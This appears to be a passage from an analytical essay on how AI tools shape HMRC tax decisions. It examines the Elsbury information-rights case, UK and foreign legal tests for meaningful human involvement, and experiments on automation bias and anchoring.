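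HMRC is also considering a tool mainly for drafting responses to public misinformation about tax. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that the tool would find claims on the internet, check them against official advice and draft a response for a human to review and sign off. Its mistakes wouldn't decide anyone's tax bill. But as in the invented R&D case, software would find the material, assess it and write the answer before a person signs.

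### The *Elsbury* case

Much of what HMRC has said about generative AI and R&D claims followed a dispute that began in 2023. On 14 December that year, Thomas Elsbury, the founder of a specialist R&D tax relief business, asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used large language models. The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) sets out his request in full. He asked what the team used the models for, how HMRC had chosen them and how it protected taxpayers' data. He also asked for its policies on human oversight, its future plans, and any studies of how the models affected the accuracy and outcomes of enquiries, which would be direct evidence of the models' influence.

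The Freedom of Information Act 2000 normally requires a public authority to say whether it holds information that someone requests, and to provide it. An authority can withhold the information if disclosure would be likely to harm the collection of tax. It can also refuse to say whether the information exists, if confirming or denying this would do the same harm. In both cases it must show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

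On 8 January 2024 HMRC replied that it held the information but was withholding it. It kept to that position in May after an internal review, and sent Elsbury some links to published material. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) handles complaints about such refusals, and one link in its *Decision notice* (2024) leads to an HMRC blog post from July 2017, more than five years before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2024, during the Commissioner's investigation, HMRC said that its earlier response had been incorrect and that it should have refused to confirm or deny holding any information.

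HMRC argued that confirming or denying that it held the information would give people who wanted to defraud the R&D scheme an insight into how it deals with non-compliance. The Commissioner agreed in November 2024. Fraudsters might look for ways to avoid detection if HMRC confirmed that it held the information, or conclude that there was nothing to avoid if it denied this. The Commissioner thought the uncertainty was a powerful deterrent.

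In August 2025, Elsbury won an appeal in the First-tier Tribunal's General Regulatory Chamber, which handles information rights and doesn't hear tax appeals. HMRC wasn't a party to the case. The Commissioner was, but didn't attend the hearing or send a representative.

The tribunal called HMRC's change of position "untenable" because HMRC had confirmed twice that it held the information. It also found that HMRC had provided no evidence for its submissions about the harm to tax collection. Part of the tribunal's reasoning on this point is in a confidential annex.

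On the public interest, HMRC had argued that the public already had enough information about R&D compliance for a proper debate. But the Commissioner had found nothing in public that undermined HMRC's refusal to confirm or deny whether its R&D team used AI. The tribunal reasoned that if no public information revealed this, HMRC could hardly have met the need for transparency about it.

The tribunal also thought that secrecy might be discouraging honest companies from claiming. Elsbury said annual claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 to 66,000, and some small businesses had repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000 to avoid the cost of an enquiry. The tribunal found it plausible that discouraging honest claims explained the fall as much as deterring fraud did. This part of its reasoning is weaker, because nobody was there to challenge Elsbury's account and nothing in the decision distinguishes between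 the two explanations.

HMRC's argument about fraud is reasonable for some earlier AI outputs. A fraudster who knew exactly what made a model flag a claim could submit one that stayed just below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for a tool that drafts letters, because knowing that software wrote a letter doesn't help anyone avoid an enquiry. A summariser is somewhere in between, since someone might write a report to mislead it. Still, HMRC told a public meeting about its summariser seven months after the tribunal's decision, so it apparently came to accept that disclosing the existence of such a tool was safe.

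The tribunal ordered HMRC to state within 35 working days whether it held the information in each part of the request. If it did, it had to provide the information or issue a formal refusal with reasons. HMRC could therefore have complied without revealing anything about how its officers worked. Confirming that it held information wouldn't have proved that it used AI either, because the request covered policies and future plans, and an authority can have a policy that bans a tool.

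### Whether the tribunal found that HMRC had used AI

The tribunal did not find that HMRC had used AI on R&D claims, although some accounts of the case say it did. The mistake is understandable, because the tribunal stated among its findings of fact that letters from HMRC to claimants indicated the use of AI. It based this on Elsbury's evidence, which neither the Commissioner nor HMRC had disputed. Later in the decision, it referred to HMRC's "use (or not)" of AI and to a belief among taxpayers that officers were using it. The tribunal had to decide whether HMRC could refuse to confirm or deny that it held information, so it did not need to decide whether a person or AI had written any particular letter.

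Elsbury's evidence included American spellings and em dashes. He also said some letters were convincingly written but didn't fit the facts of the claim, and others were nonsensical. These are reasons to ask questions, but each has ordinary explanations. An officer's word processor may be set to American English, or the officer may have copied a phrase from an American technical website. Generic wording is even less informative, because HMRC requires officers to open enquiries with standard letters.

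Letters that misunderstand the technology can also be explained without AI. HMRC told the March 2026 meeting that it does not present its caseworkers as experts in the fields they examine. Someone at the meeting complained that enquiry letters still began with questions the company had already answered in its form and report. Another person said that caseworkers were waiting three or four months for help from HMRC's digital specialists on software claims. Elsbury himself told the tribunal that several members of staff might work on one small company's case, and that their letters gave no individual's name. This arrangement alone could produce inconsistent and repetitive letters.

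An American spelling can be weak evidence that an officer used AI to draft a letter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose HMRC sends 1,000 letters and officers used AI to draft 50 of them. American spellings appear in 30 of those 50 letters (60%) and in 95 of the other 950 (10%). Although American spellings are six times as common in the letters drafted with AI, officers used AI for only 30 of the 125 letters that contain them, or 24%.

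If officers had used AI for 500 of the 1,000 letters, and the spellings were as common within each group as before, the share would rise to about 86%. Interpreting the spellings therefore requires knowing roughly how often officers use AI, which is the point in dispute. Elsbury had also seen letters that clients and advisers chose to share, and people are more likely to share a strange letter than a normal one. The absence of American spellings wouldn't prove much either, since an officer can ask a language model for British English. Drafts, document histories and records of which websites staff visited would be far better evidence, and probably only HMRC has them.

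### HMRC's reply and the claims of unauthorised use

HMRC answered Elsbury's request in autumn 2025. It said that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI and that the technology was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters", according to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*, which cites the Financial Times.

But tax advisers who said they knew about the matter claimed that individual caseworkers had used AI on R&D claims in 2023, against official policy. One unnamed source said that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" in its small business compliance directorate in 2024 for using AI in correspondence. Another said the practice had stopped and had prompted HMRC's leaders to introduce new training. Elsbury called HMRC's reply "smoke and mirrors". Richard Lewis, of the R&D claims company Pronovotech, had a letter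 from 2024 in which HMRC said it did not use AI to prepare its correspondence.

The allegations come from anonymous sources, and some of the advisers who repeat them make their living from R&D claims that HMRC challenges. But the allegations are specific, and HMRC's reported response did not directly rule them out. HMRC repeated that it did not use the technology for R&D claims, said that a human opens, manages and decides each enquiry, and warned that staff who misused AI would face disciplinary action.

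HMRC could accurately say that, as a matter of policy, the team didn't use generative AI, even if a few members had used it without permission. The accountancy firm Azets made a similar point, noting that HMRC gave no details of how it limits informal use by caseworkers. If the advisers are right, a human still decided each enquiry, as HMRC said, but some officers signed letters drafted by a chatbot without the taxpayer, or perhaps the officer's manager, knowing.

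Unauthorised use of AI makes its influence especially hard to measure. HMRC can log what an approved tool produces and compare it with the final letter. But if an officer pastes a company's report into a public chatbot and copies the answer back, the case file may contain only the officer's letter. The company's confidential research may also have left HMRC's systems.

HMRC told the March 2026 meeting that its small business team was no longer opening new R&D enquiries, and that new ones would go to a specialist team where each case has an owner. This should at least make it easier to identify who made the final decision and ask how they reached it.

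### The transparency standard

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), UK government departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool within the standard's scope, without waiting for a freedom of information request. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become a requirement for all central departments, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. HMRC was in the first group of departments that had to comply.

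*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires records only for tools that interact directly with the public or have "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The second test is close to the question of how much a tool's earlier output shaped the result, so a department can't apply it properly just by noting that a human makes the final decision.

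*Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* supports this reading. In one of its examples, a machine learning score could fall within scope even though it only helps a department determine someone's eligibility for benefits. By the same logic, a score that helps HMRC decide whom to investigate would seem to qualify.

Summaries and drafts are harder to classify because their influence depends on how officers use them. A department would need some evidence of that use before it could tell whether a summariser's influence is significant. Without it, the department might treat the tool as an office aid, like a search function. That could be right if officers always read the full report with an open mind, but it would be wrong in the invented R&D case. Copilot is also difficult to classify because one officer may use it to arrange meetings and another to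 draft the reasons for a closure notice.

The standard also allows exemptions. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the government published its policy on scope and exemptions in December 2024. The obvious reason for a tax authority to seek an exemption for a risk model is the one HMRC gave in *Elsbury*, that disclosure would help fraudsters. This is a fair reason to withhold the model's thresholds and factor weights, but a poor one for withholding its existence, since ministers have already told Parliament that HMRC uses predictive analytics to choose cases.

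Enforcement looks fairly light. A department seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must explain how it is meeting the requirement, but answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection.

HMRC may also have had trouble knowing what it had to disclose. Horton reports that Mitton said in April 2026 that it was "almost impossible" to keep track of all the department's AI activity, and that separate teams had sometimes bought similar tools. HMRC was setting up a central team and a single route for new AI projects to deal with this. Mitton also said that HMRC was considering publishing more about where it uses AI, where it doesn't, and why.

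## How the law tests whether a human decided

Under data protection law, a taxpayer has extra rights if software alone made a significant decision about them, but not if a person was meaningfully involved. Tax law has separate and mostly older rules about what an officer must think, believe or sign. Legislators didn't design any of these rules to measure how much earlier AI outputs influenced a person's decision, though some come closer than others.

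### Meaningful human involvement

The UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, controls how organisations use personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a "significant decision" as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person whose data it concerns. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so a process can include a person and still count as solely automated.

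An organisation may make most significant decisions this way, but Article 22C then requires it to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new system doesn't apply to decisions made before February 2026. Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health information, which HMRC may receive when a taxpayer gives illness as the reason for a late return.

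Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, including their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A risk indicator for a sole trader would normally fit that definition. This requirement is the closest the UK test comes to addressing influence, but the Act doesn't set a level of profiling at which human involvement stops being meaningful.

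Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that set whether human involvement in a particular kind of case counts as meaningful. These could make the test more precise or weaker. Ministers don't appear to have made any as of October 2026.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than for HMRC. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would pass that test if an officer had a "reject" button, even if the officer never considered whether to press it.

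However, the UK GDPR protects people, not companies. The software company in the invented R&D case couldn't use Article 22A to challenge the refusal of its £60,000, even if the tax officer had signed the letter without reading it. Much of the argument about AI and R&D relief, including *Elsbury*, therefore concerns taxpayers this test doesn't cover. A sole trader who receives an assessment is in a better position because the UK GDPR protects them as an individual.

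### What the regulator expects of the human

The ICO, which regulates data protection, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by October. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Regulations made this year require the Commissioner to write that code, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. For now, HMRC has the Act and a draft interpretation of it to work from.

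In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the part of the draft that matters most here, the ICO sets out what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
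- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the human should meet its criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. HMRC's review of 400 settled cases in 2025–26 was useful quality control, but it couldn't count as meaningful human involvement in the other cases. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

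The ICO also expects the human to step in before the organisation applies the decision to the person. A statutory review by a second HMRC officer comes too late to make the original decision a human one, though it might serve as one of the safeguards for an automated decision. The system designers' work doesn't count as human involvement in the decision either, because they finished it long before the taxpayer's case arose.

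The ICO's examples of decisions with a legal effect include "determining tax liabilities due" and issuing a penalty. An assessment on a sole trader is therefore clearly significant. An automatic £100 penalty for a late return is less obvious. The ICO also says that software isn't making a decision if it applies a simple rule that a human has already set, and gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. By that reasoning, a fixed penalty might fall outside the rules even though it has a legal effect and no officer looked at it.

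The UK test depends on how well the human took part, not on how much the software changed the decision. In the earlier example of the trader with missing income, the officer first estimated £10,000, saw a suggested figure of £20,000 and settled on £16,000. If the officer understood the tool, examined the invoices and had the authority to choose any figure, the involvement was meaningful, even though the tool moved the officer 60% of the way towards its answer. Another officer might sign the £20,000 assessment without looking at anything, when working through the invoices alone would have led to exactly the same figure. That officer's involvement wouldn't be meaningful, even though the tool had no influence on the amount.

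Under the ICO's draft, an officer can agree with the tool and still be meaningfully involved in the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then issues a warning for lateness. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager did what the system's flag suggested. The draft says the review should have an "actual impact on the outcome", but the ICO can't mean this literally, because an officer who agreed with the tool could then never show meaningful involvement.

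Machine summaries are harder to classify. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect. HMRC could reasonably say the same about most document summaries, which don't fix anyone's tax. But a summary can still prevent the later human decision from being meaningful. If an officer decides a trader's case from half a page that omits the decisive invoice, it is hard to see how the officer has considered "the relevant data". HMRC might answer that the officer based the decision on the summary and read it carefully. Accepting that answer would make the fifth requirement nearly worthless, because the software's output would determine which facts the officer had to consider. The final guidance would be clearer if it required the human to consider the underlying documents.

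### What token review looks like

The ICO has examined this problem most closely in recruitment. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports that most of the employers it engaged with thought their tools supported decisions rather than making them. They pointed out that hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and chose the candidates themselves. The evidence suggested to the ICO that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions.

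In the ICO's case study, a tool gives each candidate a red, amber or green score. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections were solely automated, even though a human clicked the button each time.

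This test is stricter than one might expect from HMRC's public statements. The manager had authority, training and access to the evidence, but failed the test because they didn't use them. The ICO also judged the candidates separately, so the same manager could make a human decision about one person and an automated decision about the next. A tax authority can't show that a human decided all its cases by describing its procedure, because the test depends on what the officer did in each case.

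The comparison with case selection in tax needs care, because a candidate whom nobody looks at loses the job, while a taxpayer whose return nobody looks at usually keeps it as filed and avoids an enquiry. A closer equivalent to the red candidates would be repayment claims with high risk scores that an officer refuses after a glance, while reading the low-risk claims properly.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argues that the ICO's guidance leaves a "massive loophole" where a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. The recruitment findings answer part of this objection, because the ICO would treat a decision as having no human involvement if the person merely applied the result. EPIC's objection is stronger where the officer thinks seriously about the conclusion but has nothing else to go on. Such an officer isn't quite rubber-stamping the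 conclusion, but can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible.

The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Tax Journal, HMRC says in its privacy notice that its use of AI "does not replace human judgement" and that customer service processes always involve human agents. HMRC is promising that a human will be involved, and the recruitment employers could honestly have promised the same.

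### What the tax exemptions remove

HMRC doesn't have to give taxpayers every right in the UK GDPR. The *Data Protection Act 2018* exempts personal data that an organisation uses to assess or collect tax from listed provisions of the UK GDPR, but only to the extent that applying them would be likely to prejudice that work. As with the request in *Elsbury*, the danger of helping fraudsters is a better reason for withholding the factors behind a trader's risk score than for withholding a machine summary of documents the trader sent in.

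A narrower exemption covers the classification that a government department gives someone through a tax risk assessment system, to the extent that applying certain UK GDPR provisions would stop the system from working effectively.

The general exemption doesn't appear to remove the rules on automated decisions. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Data Protection Policy* lists the articles relevant to exemptions of this kind, including the rights to information, correction, erasure and objection. The list stops at Article 21, before the rules on automated decisions. The 2018 Act's list, as first enacted, also included fair and transparent processing, but left the requirement for a lawful basis in place. So HMRC should still have to offer the Article 22C safeguards if it makes a significant decision about someone's tax without meaningful human involvement.

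It is difficult for a trader to find out whether an officer was meaningfully involved in a decision. Under Schedule 6 to the 2025 Act, the specific right to information about automated decision-making depends on whether the decision requires the safeguards for automated decisions, and HMRC makes the first judgement about that. If HMRC concludes that its officer was meaningfully involved, the trader loses both the safeguards and the right to the information that would help them dispute that conclusion. A general request for personal data may still produce useful information, subject to the tax exemptions.

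Criminal investigations come under a separate part of the 2018 Act with similar definitions. Under that part, an authority can withhold the safeguards for several reasons, including to avoid obstructing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, which is compulsory only in this situation.

### When the score is the decision

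The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions, an argument much like HMRC's.

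In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court had to decide whether producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU GDPR. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automated. The third condition was harder to meet, because producing a score does not by itself deny anyone a loan. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", the court held that producing it was itself a decision with significant effects. It left open the possibility that the bank's own act was a second decision.

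The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA. The bank couldn't have provided one either, because it generally didn't know the logic. SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

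A tax authority first has to settle which decision the risk indicator is supposed to determine. In the example with Groups A and B, the flag completely determined who faced an enquiry. But half of those enquiries ended without an adjustment, so the flag didn't determine anyone's tax. The *SCHUFA* reasoning would therefore fit the choice of case much better than the final assessment.

An enquiry would still need to have a significant enough effect. The ICO gives the example of a hospital that uses software's predictions of patients' risk levels to decide who needs urgent attention, without meaningful human involvement. Waiting for treatment while ill is much more serious than answering a tax officer's letter. But an enquiry can cause a sole trader months of worry and leave them with a large accountant's bill, and the ICO lists financial circumstances among the things to consider. A long and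 intrusive enquiry might qualify, though a brief one that asks for a single bank statement probably wouldn't.

The analogy is much closer when the tool suggests an amount. If it suggests that a trader left £20,000 off a return, and officers almost always adopt its figures, the figure looks a lot like SCHUFA's score, and the officer's signature like the bank's refusal.

One reason a court might not extend *SCHUFA* to tax is that the concern about a gap in protection arose from a situation with three parties. A tax authority usually produces the score, holds the information about it and makes the final decision, so a taxpayer knows which organisation to ask. The gap could still reappear inside the authority if the officer can't explain the score and the analysts who can never deal with taxpayers. Using a private supplier such as Quantexa could widen it.

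The preamble to the EU's GDPR also expressly allows a country's law to authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, with safeguards, so a tax score could be an automated decision and still be lawful. In Britain, courts may take EU rulings made after 2020 into account but don't have to follow them, and Parliament has since changed the wording that the court interpreted. The UK test now focuses on human involvement in "the taking of the decision", which gives HMRC a fair argument that only the officer's decision matters. The taxpayer could reply that the ICO defines a decision as a conclusion that may influence later actions, and that a risk score fits this definition.

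The evidence also has a weakness. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for legal commentary, notes that the court in *SCHUFA* relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on scores. A refusal rate near 100% fits that description but is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. The court didn't need to resolve that ambiguity, but anyone using the case to measure influence would need to.

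The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because its preamble says that systems meant for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

### What a UK tax officer must believe

UK tax law sometimes depends on what was in an officer's mind. The clearest example is a discovery assessment, because an officer must first "discover" that the taxpayer has paid too little.

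In *Anderson v HMRC* (2018), the Upper Tribunal explained that the officer must actually believe that the available information points towards an underpayment. Suspicion is not enough, but the officer doesn't have to think an underpayment more likely than not. The belief must also be one that a reasonable officer could hold.

A risk indicator alone might not justify that belief. An officer could argue that it does, because half of the flagged returns in the Groups A and B example were wrong, far above the usual 5%. But the flag doesn't identify any missing income, so a tribunal might well call it grounds for suspicion and expect the officer to look further. An officer who had compared the return with the trader's bank records would have a much stronger case.

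The *Anderson* test is useful to a taxpayer because HMRC has to prove that an officer made a discovery. The officer may have to give evidence, and the taxpayer's representative can ask what they read and why they found it convincing. Their answers could show that the officer's belief came from a machine summary. That wouldn't necessarily defeat the assessment, because the officer still held the belief. The taxpayer would have to show that no reasonable officer could have held it on the available information.

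In *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a discovery doesn't go stale, so HMRC doesn't lose the power to assess merely by waiting, provided it keeps to the statutory time limits. HMRC still lost the case, because the taxpayer hadn't deliberately made his return inaccurate. Under the ruling on staleness, months or years can pass between an officer forming a belief and HMRC acting on it. By then, the officer may struggle to remember which screen or document came first.

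Many of HMRC's other acts don't depend on a belief. Taxpayers had challenged late-filing penalties, arguing that a computer, not an officer, had issued the notice requiring a return. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, with or without a computer. The section's examples include giving notice to file a return, making an assessment and determining a penalty. The section also applies retrospectively.

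It is doubtful that section 103 lets a computer make a discovery, even if a broad reading would let it do almost all of an officer's other work. A computer can issue an assessment, but a discovery requires a state of mind, the belief that the information points towards an underpayment. HMRC could argue that discovering an underpayment is just another thing an officer is capable of doing, so section 103 covers it. Nathwani recommends legislation that expressly empowers HMRC to use AI in these decisions, so that its use isn't open to challenge, and that includes safeguards taxpayers could enforce. That would be better than leaving a tribunal to decide how far a provision aimed at routine notices extends.

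Closure notices have a mental element too. Nathwani points out that, for income tax, the officer must state an opinion on whether the return needs amending. In an appeal, however, the tribunal mainly decides how much tax is due, based on the evidence. If the software company appealed, its engineers could explain the passage on page eleven, and the tribunal could restore the £60,000 without establishing whether the officer had read that page. An appeal is therefore a poor way to find out how a wrong result came about, even though it is a strong remedy for one.

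### A mental process, independent reasons or a signature

In Australia's leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer with a large debt received a computer-generated letter under a deputy commissioner's name, with an offer to accept a lump sum described as including interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the rest of his interest. An officer had entered information into a template but hadn't checked the resulting letter.

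The Full Federal Court found for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter looked like an expression of a decision, but no officer had considered whether to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on what the authorities tell them.

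The majority in *Pintarich* looked behind the name on the letter, as a test for influence would have to do, but only for the presence of a mental process. The officer in the R&D case compared the draft with the summary, corrected a date and concluded that the claim should fail. That is a mental process, however heavily the software had shaped it. The result in *Pintarich* is also uncomfortable because the taxpayer suffered from the lack of human thought. An authority could use the same argument to escape any automated letter that turned out to be generous.

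Indian courts have examined the quality of the officer's thinking more closely. Under the Income-tax Act 1961, an officer who wanted to reopen a completed assessment traditionally needed their own "reason to believe" that income had escaped tax. In cases such as *Meenakshi Overseas* (Delhi High Court, 2017), the officer adopted the conclusion of a report from the tax department's investigation wing without independently considering the material. Courts call this "borrowed satisfaction" and have cancelled reopened assessments because of it.

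The rule developed from cases where officers relied on human colleagues, but it would apply easily to software. A court reads the officer's recorded reasons to see how the officer got from the evidence to the belief. If the reasons merely repeat the conclusion of someone else's report, nothing connects the evidence to the belief. An officer who wrote that a model had scored a return at 92 and that income must therefore be missing would fail this test. But an officer might pass by asking a language model to write out the missing steps, since fluent reasons can hide the fact that nobody reasoned. India's Parliament also made the rule less important in 2021, when it allowed information from the tax board's risk management strategy to start the reopening process. In most cases, an officer still had to consider the taxpayer's reply before going further.

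*KMG Wires* (2025) shows what a court can do when the software's mistakes are visible. A tax officer had made large additions to a company's income, citing earlier court decisions, some of which the company said it couldn't find. The Bombay High Court accepted that those decisions didn't exist. It cancelled the assessment, sent the case back for a new one, and warned that officials exercising judicial functions must check AI output before using it.

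The court could reach that result from the assessment alone, without logs, drafts or an estimate of what the officer would have decided without help, because a citation to a non-existent case is good evidence that the officer hadn't read it. The court also criticised the officer for overlooking a supplier's reply that supported the company's purchases, an omission that only someone who knew about the reply could have noticed. Similarly, the engineers who wrote page eleven could see that HMRC's letter had ignored it, though they couldn't tell whether a person or a summariser had left it out.

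Section 6751(b) of the US Internal Revenue Code requires the immediate supervisor of the person who first determines a tax penalty to personally approve it in writing. Congress wanted to stop officials from threatening penalties as a bargaining tool. Taxpayers have since fought many cases over when the supervisor must sign, and the government has lost some large penalties because the signature came too late.

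The Tax Court has shown much less interest in what the supervisor did before signing. In *Belair Woods v Commissioner* (2020), it held that written approval was enough and refused to require proof of how thorough the supervisor's review had been. This is sensible in that a signed and dated form is easy to check, and judges would otherwise have to examine a private conversation between two officials in every penalty case. But it means the court doesn't distinguish between a supervisor who spends five seconds on the form and one who spends an afternoon on the file.

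The section also has an exception for penalties that a computer calculates automatically. In *Walquist v Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied it to a penalty that software had determined without human involvement, so the penalty didn't need the supervisor's signature it would have needed if an official had determined it. Congress presumably thought that automated penalties wouldn't be used as threats, which is reasonable, but the exception means that the most automated penalties receive the least human scrutiny.

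### Which tests could detect influence

Suppose a sole trader could challenge the same assessment in each of these courts. The officer had read only a machine summary, which omitted the decisive invoice, and had signed a draft assessment based on that summary.

The penalty would pass the American test as long as a supervisor had signed it in time. The decision would also pass the Australian test, because the officer did reach a conclusion. Under *Anderson*, a tribunal could learn about the summary by questioning the officer, and might decide that no reasonable officer would have stopped at the summary. The Indian courts would have a good chance of noticing the problem if the officer's reasons failed to deal with the invoice, but would be less likely to notice it if the draft had explained the invoice away convincingly.

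The UK data protection test could expose the officer's failure to consider the evidence, particularly if HMRC had kept the record that the ICO recommends. It is better suited to this than the other tests of the officer's conduct because it covers training, authority and the data the officer considered. But the result would be the same whether or not the invoice would have changed the officer's mind. Only *SCHUFA* makes the effect of the earlier output the central issue. To use it properly, the trader would need figures on how often officers follow the tool, which the tax authority would hold. Ideally, the trader would also have figures on what similar officers decide without the tool, but the authority might never have collected them.

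Selection effects are the hardest to challenge in court. In the Groups A and B example, every adjustment was correct, so a taxpayer in Group A who appealed against one would rightly lose. Someone would have to examine the model's choices across the whole set of returns to find the gap between the groups. German law is closer to this approach, as it sets requirements for the tax risk system itself.

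## Experiments on scores, summaries and drafted replies

Experimenters can give the same case to hundreds of people, vary what the software shows them and compare their answers. This gets much closer to D(0), the decision a person would have made without the output, than a court can by asking whether one officer considered the evidence in one case. But the participants have mostly been students, doctors, police officers or recruiters, so applying the results to tax officers takes some care.

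Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. He concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. The experimental results are more varied than that conclusion implies. Some people follow a machine's advice even when it is plainly wrong, others reject good advice, and many accept whatever agrees with what they already thought.

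### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, despite evidence against it. The officer in the invented R&D case made an omission error by missing the engineers' account on page eleven, and a commission error by signing the refusal that the software had drafted.

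Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

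A tax officer is under less time pressure than the students flying the simulator. But the students only had to glance at a few gauges to catch the aid's mistakes, while an officer may have to read fourteen pages to find out that a summary has left something out. So omission errors could well be a bigger problem in tax enquiries than in the simulator.

Anchoring may make a summary more persuasive when people read it first, and it also happens with numbers. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave legal professionals a shoplifting case and asked them to throw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded, before choosing a sentence. Those who threw a three chose about five months on average, and those who threw a nine chose about eight. The sample was small, but the participants were trained, had a case file in front of them and knew the number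 was meaningless.

An officer with automation bias checks too little, whereas an anchored officer may check everything and still settle too near the software's figure. Telling officers to distrust the tool is therefore weak protection against anchoring, since the dice in the sentencing experiment influenced people who had no reason to trust them. Even with a sceptical officer and the same invoices, the trader could face a higher assessment if the tool put the missing income at £20,000 rather than £12,000.

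### Following a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in public decisions in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result.

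Because the comparison group received human advice instead of no advice, this finding doesn't show how much the prediction itself influenced decisions. If 40% of participants in each group had followed the prediction against the evidence, the researchers would have found no difference between algorithm and expert, even though the prediction might have changed many decisions in both groups. The result does suggest that replacing a colleague's referral with a model's flag needn't make an officer more deferential. HMRC's inheritance tax investigators already receive referrals from human risk assessors, and they might treat a software score similarly.

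The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In one respect it is more worrying than following all advice equally, because a model with equal error rates for two groups could still lead to unequal decisions if officers question its mistakes about one group but accept those about the other.

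But the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence, and again no automation bias. The researchers ran it shortly after the scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants, and the earlier result could also have been partly chance. The result is encouraging because, of the three samples, the civil servants most resemble HMRC's officers, though it would be less encouraging if the alertness faded along with the news coverage.

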